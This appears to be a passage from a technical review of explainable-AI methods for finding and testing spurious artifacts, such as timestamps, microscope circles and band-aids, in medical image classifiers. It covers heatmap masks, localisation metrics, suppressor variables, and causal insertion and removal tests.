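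During retraining, a loss term can use either kind of mask to penalize the class output's sensitivity to the masked pixels. Pahde and colleagues multiply each pixel's gradient by its mask weight and square the result, so a pixel with a weight of 0.5 adds a quarter of the full penalty. A soft mask therefore gives uncertain pixels less influence without requiring a threshold. Pahde and colleagues retrained networks with both kinds of mask.

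Cutting an artifact out of one image and pasting it onto another requires a binary mask. The new image is

$$\tilde{x} = m \circ x_{\text{artifact}} + (1 - m) \circ x_{\text{clean}}$$

and wherever *m* is 0.5 the result is a half-transparent band-aid, which does not occur in real photographs. A narrow soft rim may help to hide the seam, but the interior must be solid. Painting over a region, as *OASIC* does with uniform grey, also calls for a clear decision about each pixel.

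Unlike a concept direction, which is specific to one layer of one network, a mask refers to pixels, so masks from one network can be used to correct others, as Pahde and colleagues note in *Reveal to Revise*. Any errors in the masks also carry over to those networks.

### Signs that a mask is meaningless

Otsu's method returns a mask for any image whose pixels are not all identical, including images without the artifact. Suppose that the positive relevance in such an image falls off exponentially, with many weak pixels and ever fewer strong ones. If the mean is 1, the between-class variance for a cut at *t* is

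$$\sigma_b^2(t) = \frac{t^2}{e^t - 1}$$

which is largest at *t* ≈ 1.59. About 20% of the pixels lie above that cut, so the mask covers a fifth of an image that contains nothing to find. Making all the relevances a thousand times weaker would leave the mask unchanged.

The remedy is to screen images by bias score before computing any masks. Pahde and colleagues localise artifacts last, and only in images that still carry an artifact label after the rounds of ranking and checking. For new, unchecked images, the analyst needs a bias-score cut-off chosen using images with known labels.

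Thresholding can also be unreliable when the artifact is present but the relevances do not form two groups. In the forgery study, Otsu's threshold either separated two peaks or fell close to the mean of the values, and the final mask excluded maps without two peaks. Low separability, the between-class variance divided by the total variance, is a simple warning sign. The *otsuthresh* function in Octave, a free program for numerical work, returns such a score along with the threshold. The score is 0 when all pixels have the same value and 1 when they take exactly two values.

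For the ten-pixel example, the separability is 11.15 / 11.69, or 0.95. The exponential map above reaches 0.65 even though it has no groups, and evenly spread values reach 0.75, so a score of 0.7 is not evidence of a distinct region.

Some ways of preparing a heatmap make this worse. *No Masks Needed* (2025), which derives outlines in medical images from class heatmaps, applies histogram equalisation, which spreads the values evenly over the available range to increase contrast. If the equalisation were perfect, Otsu's threshold would always fall at the median and every mask would cover half the image. Large numbers of identical values, such as zeros, prevent that in practice, but equalisation still pushes the threshold towards the median, which has little to do with the object.

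Colour and brightness shifts have no region to mark. Screening by bias score does not filter them out, because the direction for raised brightness identifies bright radiographs almost perfectly. Otsu's method would then return a mask for each of these images, perhaps over the ribs or wherever else the activations are strongest. Pahde and colleagues treat brightness as impossible to localise and exclude it from every measurement that requires a mask. For an unknown artifact, two warning signs are masks that follow the anatomy from image to image and masks that have nothing visible in common even though the bias scores are all high.

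### Measuring a mask against the true region

If the true region *G* is known, two measures are common. Artifact relevance is the fraction of the heatmap's relevance that falls inside it, and intersection over union (IoU) compares the binary mask *M* with it:

$$\text{artifact relevance} = \frac{\sum_{p \in G} \max(R_p, 0)}{\sum_{p} \max(R_p, 0)}, \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap G|}{|M \cup G|}$$

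The IoU is the area shared by the mask and the true region, divided by the total area they cover together. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 when they do not overlap. Unlike the IoU, artifact relevance requires no threshold.

Using only positive relevance keeps the fraction between 0 and 1. In the two-by-two example, a fraction based on the raw values would be 3.5 / 3.1, or 1.13. All the figures below come from concept heatmaps, but researchers also calculate artifact relevance from class heatmaps to check whether a corrected network still relies on the artifact.

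Artifact relevance is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the image the artifact covers, because a map with the same relevance everywhere would have an artifact relevance equal to that share. A value of 0.5 is 25 times this baseline for a timestamp that covers 2% of the image, but only matches the baseline for an artifact that covers half of it.

Small mask errors lower IoU sharply when the object is small. For a timestamp 60 pixels wide and 12 high, a mask that extends one pixel too far on every side has an IoU of 0.83, and one that extends two pixels too far has an IoU of 0.70. *CFM* allows for this by slightly widening the true regions before comparing them with its masks.

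### Results by layer

Pahde and colleagues measured both values for the two inserted artifacts that have a true region, using concept directions from four layers of each network.

| Network and layer | Timestamp: artifact relevance | Timestamp: IoU | Microscope circle: artifact relevance | Microscope circle: IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, layer 4 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| VGG16, layer 7 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
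| VGG16, layer 10 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| VGG16, layer 13 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| ResNet50, block 1 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| ResNet50, block 2 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| ResNet50, block 3 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| ResNet50, block 4 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.04 |

Middle layers work best for the timestamp. In ResNet50, artifact relevance peaks at 0.74 in block 3, and IoU peaks at 0.68 in block 2. If the mask and the true region were the same size, an IoU of 0.68 would mean they shared about 81% of their area. That overlap is enough to show what the direction responds to, but a timestamp cut out with this mask would have ragged edges.

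In VGG16, the timestamp's IoU is higher than its artifact relevance at every layer, because thresholding discards faint relevance spread over the rest of the picture. For example, if 1,000 timestamp pixels each had relevance 1 and 49,000 other pixels each had relevance 0.018, artifact relevance would be only 0.53, yet the binary mask would be perfect. A soft mask would keep all the faint relevance.

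Layer 4 of VGG16 is the best of the four for ranking timestamped images, but only 18% of its relevance falls on the timestamp. A plausible reason is that early layers respond to bright strokes of any kind. The digits contain the strongest strokes, so ranking images by the highest activation in each map works, but weaker strokes all over the tissue also receive relevance.

The same layer is sometimes best for both ranking and locating. For the timestamp in ResNet50, block 3 gives both the best ranking and the highest artifact relevance. For the microscope circle, the earliest of the four layers is best for both purposes in both networks. It still makes sense to choose the layer separately for each purpose.

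There are no such figures for real artifacts, because nobody has drawn their true outlines. Pahde and colleagues show example masks for band-aids, rulers, pacemakers and insertion tubes, and the layers they chose differ widely. In *Reveal to Revise*, they located band-aids in an early layer of VGG16, but rulers and the "L" markers in its last convolutional layer. An analyst with a new artifact could outline it by hand in a few dozen images and use those to compare layers.

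### The edge of the microscope circle

The microscope circle has a fairly high artifact relevance but a very low IoU, even at its best layer. Pahde and colleagues attribute this to the heatmaps marking only the edge of the circle.

A small calculation shows how the two measures can diverge. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels and the artifact covers 5,000 of them. The heatmap marks a strip of 1,000 pixels along the edge, half of it just inside the true region and half just outside, with equal relevance throughout. Then

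$$\text{artifact relevance} = \frac{500}{1000} = 0.5, \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{500}{5000 + 1000 - 500} \approx 0.09$$

Moving the whole strip inside the true region would raise artifact relevance to 1 but IoU only to 0.2, because four-fifths of the region would still be unmarked. An evenly spread map would also have an artifact relevance of 0.5 in this image, so artifact relevance alone could not distinguish a precise outline of the circle from a map that contains no information about it.

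The IoU may be low because the network responds to the edge of the microscope circle, while the true mask covers everything the experimenters inserted. The inside of a uniformly black area looks the same everywhere, and black patches also occur in other pictures. The long curved boundary between dark and light distinguishes the circle, and convolutional layers are good at detecting such boundaries. A network that has learned to detect the edge can recognise the circle without using the rest. If so, the heatmap is right, and the low IoU does not indicate a fault in the mask made from it. Pahde and colleagues lean towards this reading, and add that localisation may not be useful when a network's version of a concept differs from the human one.

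The attribution method could also produce the same picture, because LRP's basic rule leaves pixels with value 0 blank even if the network uses them. Whether this happens depends on how the pixel values are scaled before they enter the network. In their 2023 experiments on skin images, Pahde and colleagues shifted and rescaled the values so that black became −1, which removes this problem.

Testing two altered versions of the image could help decide between these explanations. One would replace the circle with a thin ring, and the other would keep the full black area but blur its edge. If the ring produced nearly the same bias score as the complete artifact and the blurred version did not, the heatmap would be correct.

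Whether the mask is good enough depends on its intended use. An edge mask may be enough for a loss term, which needs to cover the pixels that influence the network. It is useless for cutting out the artifact, because it would transfer only a ring. Since the shape is known, the analyst could fill in the missing area, but the filled mask would describe the object rather than the network's response to it.

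### Recent tests of spatial accuracy

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 test whether concept explanations highlight the right part of the image, mostly in everyday photographs. Their scores are hard to compare because the studies differ in how they choose a threshold and what they count as correct.

To avoid depending on one threshold, *CE-FAM* (2025) calculates the IoU for masks made from the top *n*% of pixels, for many values of *n*, and uses the area under the resulting curve. It also reports the share of each map that falls inside the true region, which is the same idea as artifact relevance. *ConceptScope* (2025) varies the threshold too, and measures how well sparse autoencoder features outline 150 kinds of object and scenery in 2,000 photographs. Its score, the area under the precision-recall curve, is high when the masks cover most of the true region and little else. The features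 scored 0.399, against 0.302 and 0.098 for attention maps from two models that process both images and text. The features did best on large regions such as lakes, so they may outline small artifacts less well.

Pixel accuracy, the percentage of pixels the mask labels correctly, makes masks look better than IoU does. For a timestamp that covers 2% of an image, an empty mask would have a pixel accuracy of 98% and an IoU of 0. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports a pixel accuracy of 70.9% but a mean IoU of 46.2% for the original concept maps. Separating the object from other content in the maps raised pixel accuracy by about 1 point and mean IoU by about 1.5 points.

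Controls make a test more informative. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) compares heatmaps for concepts that fit a bird species, such as a blue-grey body for the indigo bunting, with heatmaps for concepts that don't, such as a red face. The heatmaps for fitting concepts marked the bird, and the others scored close to zero. But the true region was the whole bird, so a heatmap for the body would count as correct even if it marked the tail. The fixed cutoffs also limit the IoU. On a grid of 49 patches, the top 10% is about 5 patches, so the IoU for a bird that covers 15 patches cannot exceed about one third.

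*CFM* includes a measure that penalises masks on images without the object. When only the concept or only the labelled object is present, the image contributes an IoU of 0 to the average. A method that always produces a mask would score lower on this measure, so the measure is a suitable test for Otsu's method without screening. The study also picks the best-matching concept for each label, so its scores are more favourable than those for a direction an analyst fixed in advance.

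*Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) checks only whether the thresholded heatmap contains the centre of the concept's true location. Marking one point per image is quicker than drawing a full outline, but the test would fail on the microscope circle, whose centre lies far from its edge.

*Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) adds a test that deletes the region belonging to a concept and measures how much the concept's score changes. An analyst can test a mask for a real artifact the same way, by painting over the marked pixels and recalculating the bias score. If the score stays high, the mask has missed part of what the direction responds to, or the paint itself resembles the artifact.

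*ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to many alterations of the same image. The method alters different regions, records how each concept's score changes, and fits a simpler model that predicts the change from the regions altered. The paper tests the method on retinal photographs, using concepts from a medical segmentation model and from a vision-language model. The segmentation model's concepts were located more accurately, while the vision-language model's were more stable under some image faults. Reliability also varied between concepts, so a good score for a timestamp is weak evidence that the same procedure will locate a pacemaker.

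## Why a marked region may not be the cause of the error

Suppose a network labels a healthy endoscopy image "disease", and a concept heatmap marks the timestamp in the corner. The heatmap is evidence that the network encodes the timestamp at that spot. Concluding that the timestamp caused the error also requires evidence that the class output depends on it and that the network would have classified this image correctly without it.

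Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, describe such claims in the language of causal inference. Dependence concerns interventions, while blame for a single error is a counterfactual, which starts from what happened and asks what would have happened otherwise. Two probabilities are useful here. Let *A* be 1 if the artifact is present and *E* be 1 if the network makes the error. Then

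$$\text{sufficiency} = P(E_{do(A=1)} = 1 \mid A = 0, E = 0)$$

$$\text{necessity} = P(E_{do(A=0)} = 0 \mid A = 1, E = 1)$$

Sufficiency is how often adding the artifact would make a correct answer wrong, and necessity is how often removing it would correct a wrong answer. They can differ a lot. The ResNet50 trained on timestamps misclassified 2% of healthy images without a timestamp and 48% of those with one. If a timestamp never turns a wrong answer into a right one, necessity is 46/48, or 0.96, but sufficiency is only 46/98, or 0.47, so adding a timestamp leaves more than half of the correct answers unchanged.

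General statements about a model hide this difference. *ExSum* (2022) points out that when people say a model relies on a watermark, they mean it tends to do so in any image with the watermark.

### From encoding to dependence

A concept heatmap would look the same if the later layers ignored the timestamp, because its calculation leaves out the class output. One way to bring the class back in is TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which measures how the class score responds to a small step along the concept direction:

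$$S(x) = \nabla g_y(a(x)) \cdot h, \qquad \text{TCAV} = \frac{\text{number of images with } S(x) > 0}{\text{number of images}}$$

Here *g_y* is the part of the network that turns the layer's activations into the score for class *y*. A TCAV score of 0.9 means that a small step towards "timestamp" would raise the "disease" score for 90% of the images. TCAV uses only the sign of each slope, so a slope of 0.001 counts as much as a slope of 10. A small step in activation space may also have a different effect from a real timestamp, which can change the activations a lot.

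Any fault in the concept direction also affects TCAV. If a pacemaker direction partly encodes heart size, a step along it will raise the score for an enlarged heart, because a good classifier's score should rise with heart size. An analyst could then conclude that the network depends on pacemakers when it uses only heart size.

Overlap in the image causes a similar confusion. Pahde and colleagues note that an artifact can cover tissue that matters for the diagnosis. For example, a dermatologist's ink line may cross the edge of a mole, and the shape of that edge is valid evidence. A mask over the ink then covers both, so if painting over the masked pixels changes the output, either could be responsible. Features can also overlap inside the network. Pahde and colleagues give the example of colour patterns that indicate a lesion, which a network may represent together with natural differences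 in skin tone, and no mask can separate the two.

The network may also use only part of the marked region, or only one of its properties. The heatmaps for the microscope circle covered only its edge, and the network that estimated bone age used the size of the "L" marker. A mask over the whole letter would be accurate but would not show that the network uses its size. Someone who replaced the letter with another of the same size might see little change and wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use the marker. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) describe a related problem with scoring heatmaps on *XAI-TRIS*, a set of test images with known informative pixels. A model that needs only some of those pixels can ignore the rest without error, so a heatmap that leaves them out may be correct.

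### From dependence to the cause of one error

Even when the class output does depend on the artifact, a second cue may be enough to produce the same wrong answer. Imagine a network that has learned to associate both timestamps (*T*) and green thumbnails (*G*) with disease, and whose "disease" score for healthy tissue is

$$3T + 3G - 2$$

with a positive score meaning "disease". An image with both has a score of 4. Removing either one lowers the score to 1, and the label stays wrong. Removing both lowers it to −2 and corrects the error. The output depends on the timestamp, and the timestamp alone would have been sufficient, but in this image it was not necessary. An analyst who removed one cue at a time might clear both. Real images can hold many such cues, as the chest radiographs from two hospital systems did.

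An artifact can cause errors even in images that do not contain it. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs after adding a translucent watermark to 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs. For such a network, a missing watermark is evidence of a cat. Its AUC was 0.92 on test images with the same imbalance but 0.79 when half of each class had the watermark. Part of this drop probably came from dogs without a watermark scoring below cats with one. A heatmap of such a dog has no watermark to highlight, even though reliance on watermarks contributed to the error.

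### Suppressor variables

The features discussed so far are all linked to the label. A network can also improve its predictions by using a feature with no such link, if it helps the network remove irrelevant variation from another feature. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure changes with age, so a model can predict the disease better from a blood pressure reading if it also uses the patient's age, although age alone does not predict the disease.

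Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, use an example with two inputs. The label *z* is 1 or −1, and *η* is noise that has nothing to do with it:

$$x_1 = z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta$$

The best predictor is *x₁ − x₂*, which cancels the noise and recovers the label exactly. Four cases show how it works.

| Label *z* | Noise *η* | *x₁* | *x₂* | *x₁ − x₂* |
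|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| −1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| −1 | −2 | −3 | −2 | −1 |

The sign of *x₁* alone gives the wrong label in the second and third rows. The value of *x₂* is the same for both labels, so it can't predict the label on its own. Yet the best predictor gives it a weight of −1, equal in magnitude to the weight on *x₁*. In the first row, LRP's basic rule splits the output of 1 into a relevance of 3 for *x₁* and −2 for *x₂*.

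The noise in the two inputs need not be identical. If its standard deviations are *s₁* and *s₂* and its correlation is *c*, the best weights are in the ratio

$$w_1 : w_2 = 1 : -\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}$$

With variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the ratio is about 1 to −1.01, so the uninformative input still gets slightly more weight than the informative one. The same effect tilts an SVM's concept direction away from the artifact, but here it occurs in the classifier that the analyst wants to explain.

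Overwriting the recorded value of *x₂* while leaving *x₁* alone changes the output, so assigning relevance to *x₂* correctly describes the function. But if the noise itself changes, *x₁* and *x₂* change together and the output stays the same. Haufe and colleagues make this point with an equivalent example, and argue that it makes the phrase "using a feature" ambiguous.

The example shows that an input can have relevance without being associated with the label. A method that assigns relevance only to inputs associated with the label has what Haufe and colleagues call the statistical association property. A spurious correlation is an association with the label, so a method without this property cannot establish one by itself. The example gives no reason to treat relevance as arbitrary or to remove *x₂*. If the noise has a standard normal distribution, a predictor without *x₂* that uses the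 sign of *x₁* is wrong 16% of the time instead of never.

That loss of accuracy also limits the popular check of deleting the most relevant features and seeing whether performance falls. Wilming and colleagues prove that this check, like SHAP, integrated gradients and several other methods, also assigns importance to the suppressor. Painting over a watermark is like overwriting *x₂* alone. Adding the watermark to a picture is closer to changing the noise, because every pixel it covers changes in a consistent way, and the output of a network that has learned to subtract watermarks should hardly change.

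The pattern approach is one method that passes the test. It computes the covariance between each input and the model's output, and this covariance is zero for *x₂*. The difference of means used for concept directions is based on the same idea. Haufe and colleagues report that newer versions for non-linear models have also done better in benchmarks.

### Suppressors in images

In photographs, background lighting can act as a suppressor. A network may use it to correct the object's colour, even if both classes are equally well lit. *XAI-TRIS* recreates this situation with small images of T-shaped and L-shaped blocks on a noisy background. When Clark and colleagues smoothed the noise, neighbouring background pixels became correlated, so pixels beside a block carried information about the noise on top of it. They tested 16 explanation methods, including LRP, on three kinds of model.

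Smoothing the background made most explanations worse. In two of the four tasks with smoothed backgrounds, a simple edge filter that doesn't use the model located the blocks better than nearly all the explanation methods. Two earlier methods designed partly to handle suppressors did well on the linear task but less well on most of the others, especially when the blocks could move and rotate.

The benchmark counts relevance on a suppressor as an error. This is appropriate for finding spurious correlations, because stopping a model from using a suppressor would make it less accurate without removing a faulty rule. Someone who wants to know which pixels the model uses could reasonably object, since those pixels include the suppressor.

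Concept heatmaps can also mark pixels outside the artifact. They explain the bias score, so any pixel that helps the model detect the artifact can receive relevance. For example, a unit that detects white digits may compare bright strokes with their dark surroundings. The surroundings can then receive relevance even though they look the same in images without a timestamp. This, along with the coarse resolution of the later layers, may explain some of the relevance just outside an artifact's true region.

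### Conspicuous features attract relevance

The watermark experiment with cats and dogs tests the problem on ordinary photographs. The group trained some networks on photographs with the watermark split unevenly between the classes, some on photographs in which half of each class had it, and some on photographs without any watermarks. Only the networks trained on the uneven split had a shortcut to learn. The group then applied five attribution methods, two of them versions of LRP, to every network on the same test images. They divided the average absolute relevance in the watermarked area by the average over the whole image.

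This ratio was around 2 for every kind of network when the picture contained a watermark, and around 1 when it didn't. The watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method, while whether the network had trained on uneven or even shares of watermarks explained 2% to 3%. A class heatmap that highlights a watermark is therefore very weak evidence that the network learned a shortcut.

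Clark and colleagues attribute the effect to salience, meaning that bright or sharply outlined features attract relevance whatever the network has learned. To test this, they reversed the encoding so that dark pixels had high values, which leaves the picture unchanged. Under LRP's epsilon rule, the watermarked area now received less relevance than the same area without a watermark, which is consistent with the rule's dependence on pixel values. Under the αβ rule, the watermarked area still received more. In a second experiment, which changed the brightness of whole images, relevance again depended much more on the test image than on the training.

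The experiment covers only one standard type of convolutional network, default settings and class heatmaps. Discarding the sign of the relevance may also have hidden a difference, because a watermark's relevance could have opposite signs in a network that subtracts it and one that counts it as evidence for "dog". Still, the result changes how to read the best-known success in this field, in which LRP highlighted the source tag on horse photographs. Clark and colleagues question whether LRP highlighted the tag because the classifier relied on it. Lapuschkin and colleagues also confirmed by intervention that the classifier did rely on the tag.

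### Testing explanations on networks with a known fault

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations would alert someone who did not know what the artifact was. They used hand radiographs labelled by bone age, knee radiographs labelled by severity of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each dataset, they tied one of three artifacts (a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background) to a single class.

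They first confirmed by intervention which networks were faulty. They took images that lacked the artifact and that the network did not already assign to the linked class, added the artifact, and measured the share whose prediction switched to that class. This share is the probability of sufficiency, with the switch as the outcome instead of the error. They counted a network as faulty if the share was above 0.85, and as normal if it was below 0.1 for every artifact and class.

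The study tested four attribution methods (gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation), along with TCAV and influence functions, which rank training images by their effect on the network's loss for a test image. It compared heatmaps using the structural similarity index (SSIM), treating 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The ranges below cover all four attribution methods and all three datasets.

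| Measure | What it compares | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known artifact (higher is better) | Faulty network's heatmap for an image with the artifact, and a map of the artifact alone | 0.47–0.88 | 0.13–0.35 |
| Unknown artifact (lower is better) | Faulty and normal networks' heatmaps for an image without the artifact | 0.32–0.75 | 0.22–0.71 |
| False alarm (lower is better) | Faulty and normal networks' heatmaps for an image with the artifact | 0.45–0.73 | 0.33–0.73 |
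| False alarm, against the artifact alone (lower is better) | Normal network's heatmap for an image with the artifact, and a map of the artifact alone | 0.41–0.81 | – |

The first row shows that the methods could find a tag in a network that used it. The last row undermines this, because heatmaps from networks that did not use the tag also resembled the "tag only" map, with similarities of 0.41 to 0.81. For gradients on the dog photographs, the normal network's heatmap matched that map more closely (0.76) than the faulty network's did (0.71). The methods failed on blur even when the artifact was known.

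These similarity scores need careful interpretation because SSIM counts two blank areas as a perfect match. A map of a small tag is mostly blank, so any sparse heatmap will resemble it to some extent. The group's scale for weak and strong similarity is based partly on comparisons between random images, which are not blank. The second row is also hard to interpret. Three of the four methods scored between 0.32 and 0.42 for the tag, so the two networks' heatmaps did differ. But separately trained networks can differ for many reasons, and a difference between their heatmaps cannot locate a tag that is not in the picture.

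TCAV did better on false alarms, since it did not wrongly flag normal networks. When the group supplied the artifacts as concepts, it detected reliance on the tag and the stripes but not on the blur. When they tested only ordinary concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the scores did not reveal the problem. Influence functions had the same limitation, because someone had to choose a test image with the artifact and then notice that the top-ranked training images had it too. Finding concepts automatically by cutting images into segments isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

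### The user study

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned only some of the participants about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median answers.

| Explanation shown | Normal model, unwarned | Normal model, warned | Faulty model, unwarned | Faulty model, warned |
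|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Participants rejected the faulty model only when they saw TCAV scores and had been warned about the artifact. Heatmaps did not lead them to reject it, even with the warning. Without the warning, the explanations made participants less approving of the faulty model, with a median answer of 3 (undecided) instead of 4 (approving), a statistically significant difference.

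The study did not test LRP or concept heatmaps. The 2026 watermark experiment later extended the false-alarm result to LRP class heatmaps, though without human participants. The false-alarm measure would need a different interpretation for concept heatmaps. Many normal networks have units that respond to lettering, so a concept heatmap could well mark the tag even if the network's class output ignores it. The false alarm would come from assuming that the heatmap shows what the class output depends on.

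The volunteers whom Achtibat and colleagues tested did better with unit heatmaps, but they too knew which artifact to look for.

### The case for localisation

Adebayo and colleagues describe a practitioner who inspects heatmaps one image at a time, and their measure for unknown artifacts uses images that do not contain the artifact. The procedure for locating artifacts avoids both restrictions by analysing a whole class together. If 10% of the "disease" images have a timestamp, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one. For an artifact in 1% of the images, the chance is only 26%, and someone looking through the sample could easily miss it. Clustering the class puts such images side by side. Clustering also revealed raised brightness, which, like the blur that the methods in the 2022 study failed to detect, is not a distinct object.

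Adebayo and colleagues advise naming the suspected signal and explaining images that contain it, for the class that the signal is linked to. Concept heatmaps meet the first and main condition, because a person has confirmed that the images contain the artifact before anyone computes the heatmap. But a concept heatmap does not explain the class, so it needs a separate test of the class output.

The mask makes such a test possible by specifying what to change. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups for Auditing Vision Model*, use localisation in this way, although they start from class heatmaps. Besides the suspect network, they train one network to predict an attribute that may serve as a shortcut, such as a patient's sex, and another to predict the original label from data in which that attribute is roughly balanced.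 For each image, they rank the regions by relevance in all three networks. They then measure how closely the suspect network's ranking matches the attribute network's, after subtracting what the balanced network's ranking can explain.

That subtraction partly solves the salience problem. A bright watermark that receives relevance in every network should largely cancel out, leaving regions that the suspect network shares specifically with the attribute network. The resulting map still needs careful interpretation, because the two networks can also match where both give a region unusually little relevance. The method also requires labels for the suspected attribute, so it cannot reveal a shortcut that nobody has thought of.

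Achara and colleagues group the maps and find several distinct shortcut patterns within a single dataset, with different error rates. A single average map would have blurred these patterns together. When they hide or suppress the regions that support the intended task, accuracy drops substantially, which confirms that the predictions depend on those regions. When they suppress the shortcut regions and amplify the task regions, the performance gaps between groups of images generally narrow. This intervention changes both sets of regions at once, so the narrower gaps do not show how much the shortcut regions contributed on their own.

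## Testing the cause by adding, removing or changing the artifact

An analyst who suspects that timestamps cause false "disease" labels can add a timestamp to images that lack one, remove it from images that have one, or change the network's activations to mimic either edit. Adding the artifact tests whether it is sufficient to cause the label, and removing it tests whether it is necessary. Each change also disturbs something besides the artifact, so each test needs a control.

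### Adding the artifact

In an insertion test, the analyst adds the artifact to images from other classes and counts how many predictions switch to the class linked to the artifact. Pahde and colleagues did this with their three controlled artifacts and three kinds of network, including a vision transformer (ViT). The table gives each result on clean images and then on images with the artifact. The false positive rate is the share of images from other classes that the network assigns to the linked class.

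| Artifact and linked class | Network | Accuracy | False positive rate | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microscope circle, melanoma | VGG16 | 0.85 / 0.25 | 0.04 / 0.88 | 0.88 |
| | ResNet50 | 0.87 / 0.28 | 0.02 / 0.85 | 0.85 |
| | ViT | 0.81 / 0.27 | 0.04 / 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Timestamp, disease | VGG16 | 0.97 / 0.68 | 0.02 / 0.39 | 0.38 |
| | ResNet50 | 0.97 / 0.60 | 0.02 / 0.48 | 0.47 |
| | ViT | 0.93 / 0.42 | 0.01 / 0.70 | 0.70 |
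| Raised brightness, enlarged heart | VGG16 | 0.83 / 0.52 | 0.07 / 0.58 | 0.55 |
| | ResNet50 | 0.81 / 0.42 | 0.09 / 0.73 | 0.70 |
| | ViT | 0.80 / 0.25 | 0.12 / 0.97 | 0.97 |

The last column follows from the false positive rates if adding the artifact never corrects a false positive. For the ResNet50 trained on skin lesions, it is (0.85 − 0.02) / (1 − 0.02), or 0.85. Only a fifth of the melanoma training images contained the circle, yet adding it made the network classify most non-melanoma lesions as melanoma. The timestamp's sufficiency ranges from 0.38 to 0.70 across three networks trained on the same images, so a result for one network cannot be assumed to hold for another.

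The false positive rate is more informative than accuracy. A network that classified every heart as enlarged would still be right about the patients whose hearts are enlarged, which is probably why the transformer's accuracy on bright radiographs falls no lower than 0.25. In the electrocardiogram test, inserting static lowered accuracy only from 0.96 to 0.94, while the false positive rate for a thickened heart muscle rose from 0.00 to 0.43. The task has 23 possible conditions, so errors on one of them barely change accuracy.

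### Pasting real artifacts

Experimenters can draw a timestamp onto a test image, but to add a real band-aid they have to cut it out of another photograph. In *Reveal to Revise*, Pahde and colleagues cropped artifacts from random images and pasted them onto test images. Band-aids lowered the accuracy of VGG16 from 80.1% to 71.5% and that of EfficientNet-B0, a newer convolutional network, from 85.4% to 80.1%. "L" markers lowered VGG16's accuracy on bone age from 78.6% to 62.2%. Accuracy fell much further, from 86.9% to 19.1%, with text that the group had inserted into 10% of the melanoma training images.

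Band-aids push predictions towards ordinary moles, the largest class in the skin dataset, so many predictions stay correct when a band-aid is pasted in. Those figures therefore do not show that VGG16 relies much less on band-aids than on the text.

The accuracy drop for band-aids may also include errors unrelated to band-aids. A pasted crop can include a rim of skin from the original photograph, have unnatural edges, or overlap the lesion. Pahde and colleagues acknowledge that covered clinical features limit the comparison between the two test sets. A useful control is to cut a piece of plain skin to the same outline and paste it in the same place. If the plain skin lowered VGG16's accuracy by 5 points, only 3.6 of the 8.6 points lost with the band-aid would be due to the band-aid itself.

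This test is also partly circular, because the crops came from the group's own concept heatmaps. The same localisation method supplied masks for retraining some of the networks and for measuring how much relevance remained on the artifact afterwards. If the masks always missed the outer edge of the band-aid, retraining would not penalise reliance on that edge, the pasted crops would lack it, and the relevance measure would exclude it. A network that still relied on the edge could then pass every test. Crops outlined by hand avoid this problem.

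### Removing the artifact

In a removal test, the analyst covers the artifact in each misclassified image, runs the network again, and counts how many labels become correct. If the network classifies images into eight lesion types, a change from "melanoma" to another wrong label does not count as a correction.

Removing an artifact from an image is difficult because something has to replace the missing pixels. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) studied how common replacements, such as black pixels, distort the results. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reproduces one of the paper's examples, in which a network labels a photograph of a flatworm "crossword puzzle" after random patches are removed. The network seems to be responding to the pattern of the patches. Black would be an especially poor choice for covering a ruler if the network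 has learned to associate a black circle with melanoma.

Inpainting, which fills the gap with plausible content, looks more natural but can add cues of its own. A program that continues the surrounding colours might extend a mole into the space where the ruler was and change the shape of the mole's border. With a transformer, an analyst can instead leave out the image patches that contain the artifact. Jain and colleagues found that leaving out patches made debugging more reliable, but it works less well when the artifact shares patches with the lesion.

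The usual control is to cover a region of the same size elsewhere in the same image, and this region should also have the same shape. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* warns that removing scattered pixels can disrupt a network's predictions more than removing pixels in an orderly way, so comparing a solid timestamp mask with the same number of scattered pixels would make the timestamp look less important than it is. The control region should avoid the lesion, since covering real evidence can also change the prediction.

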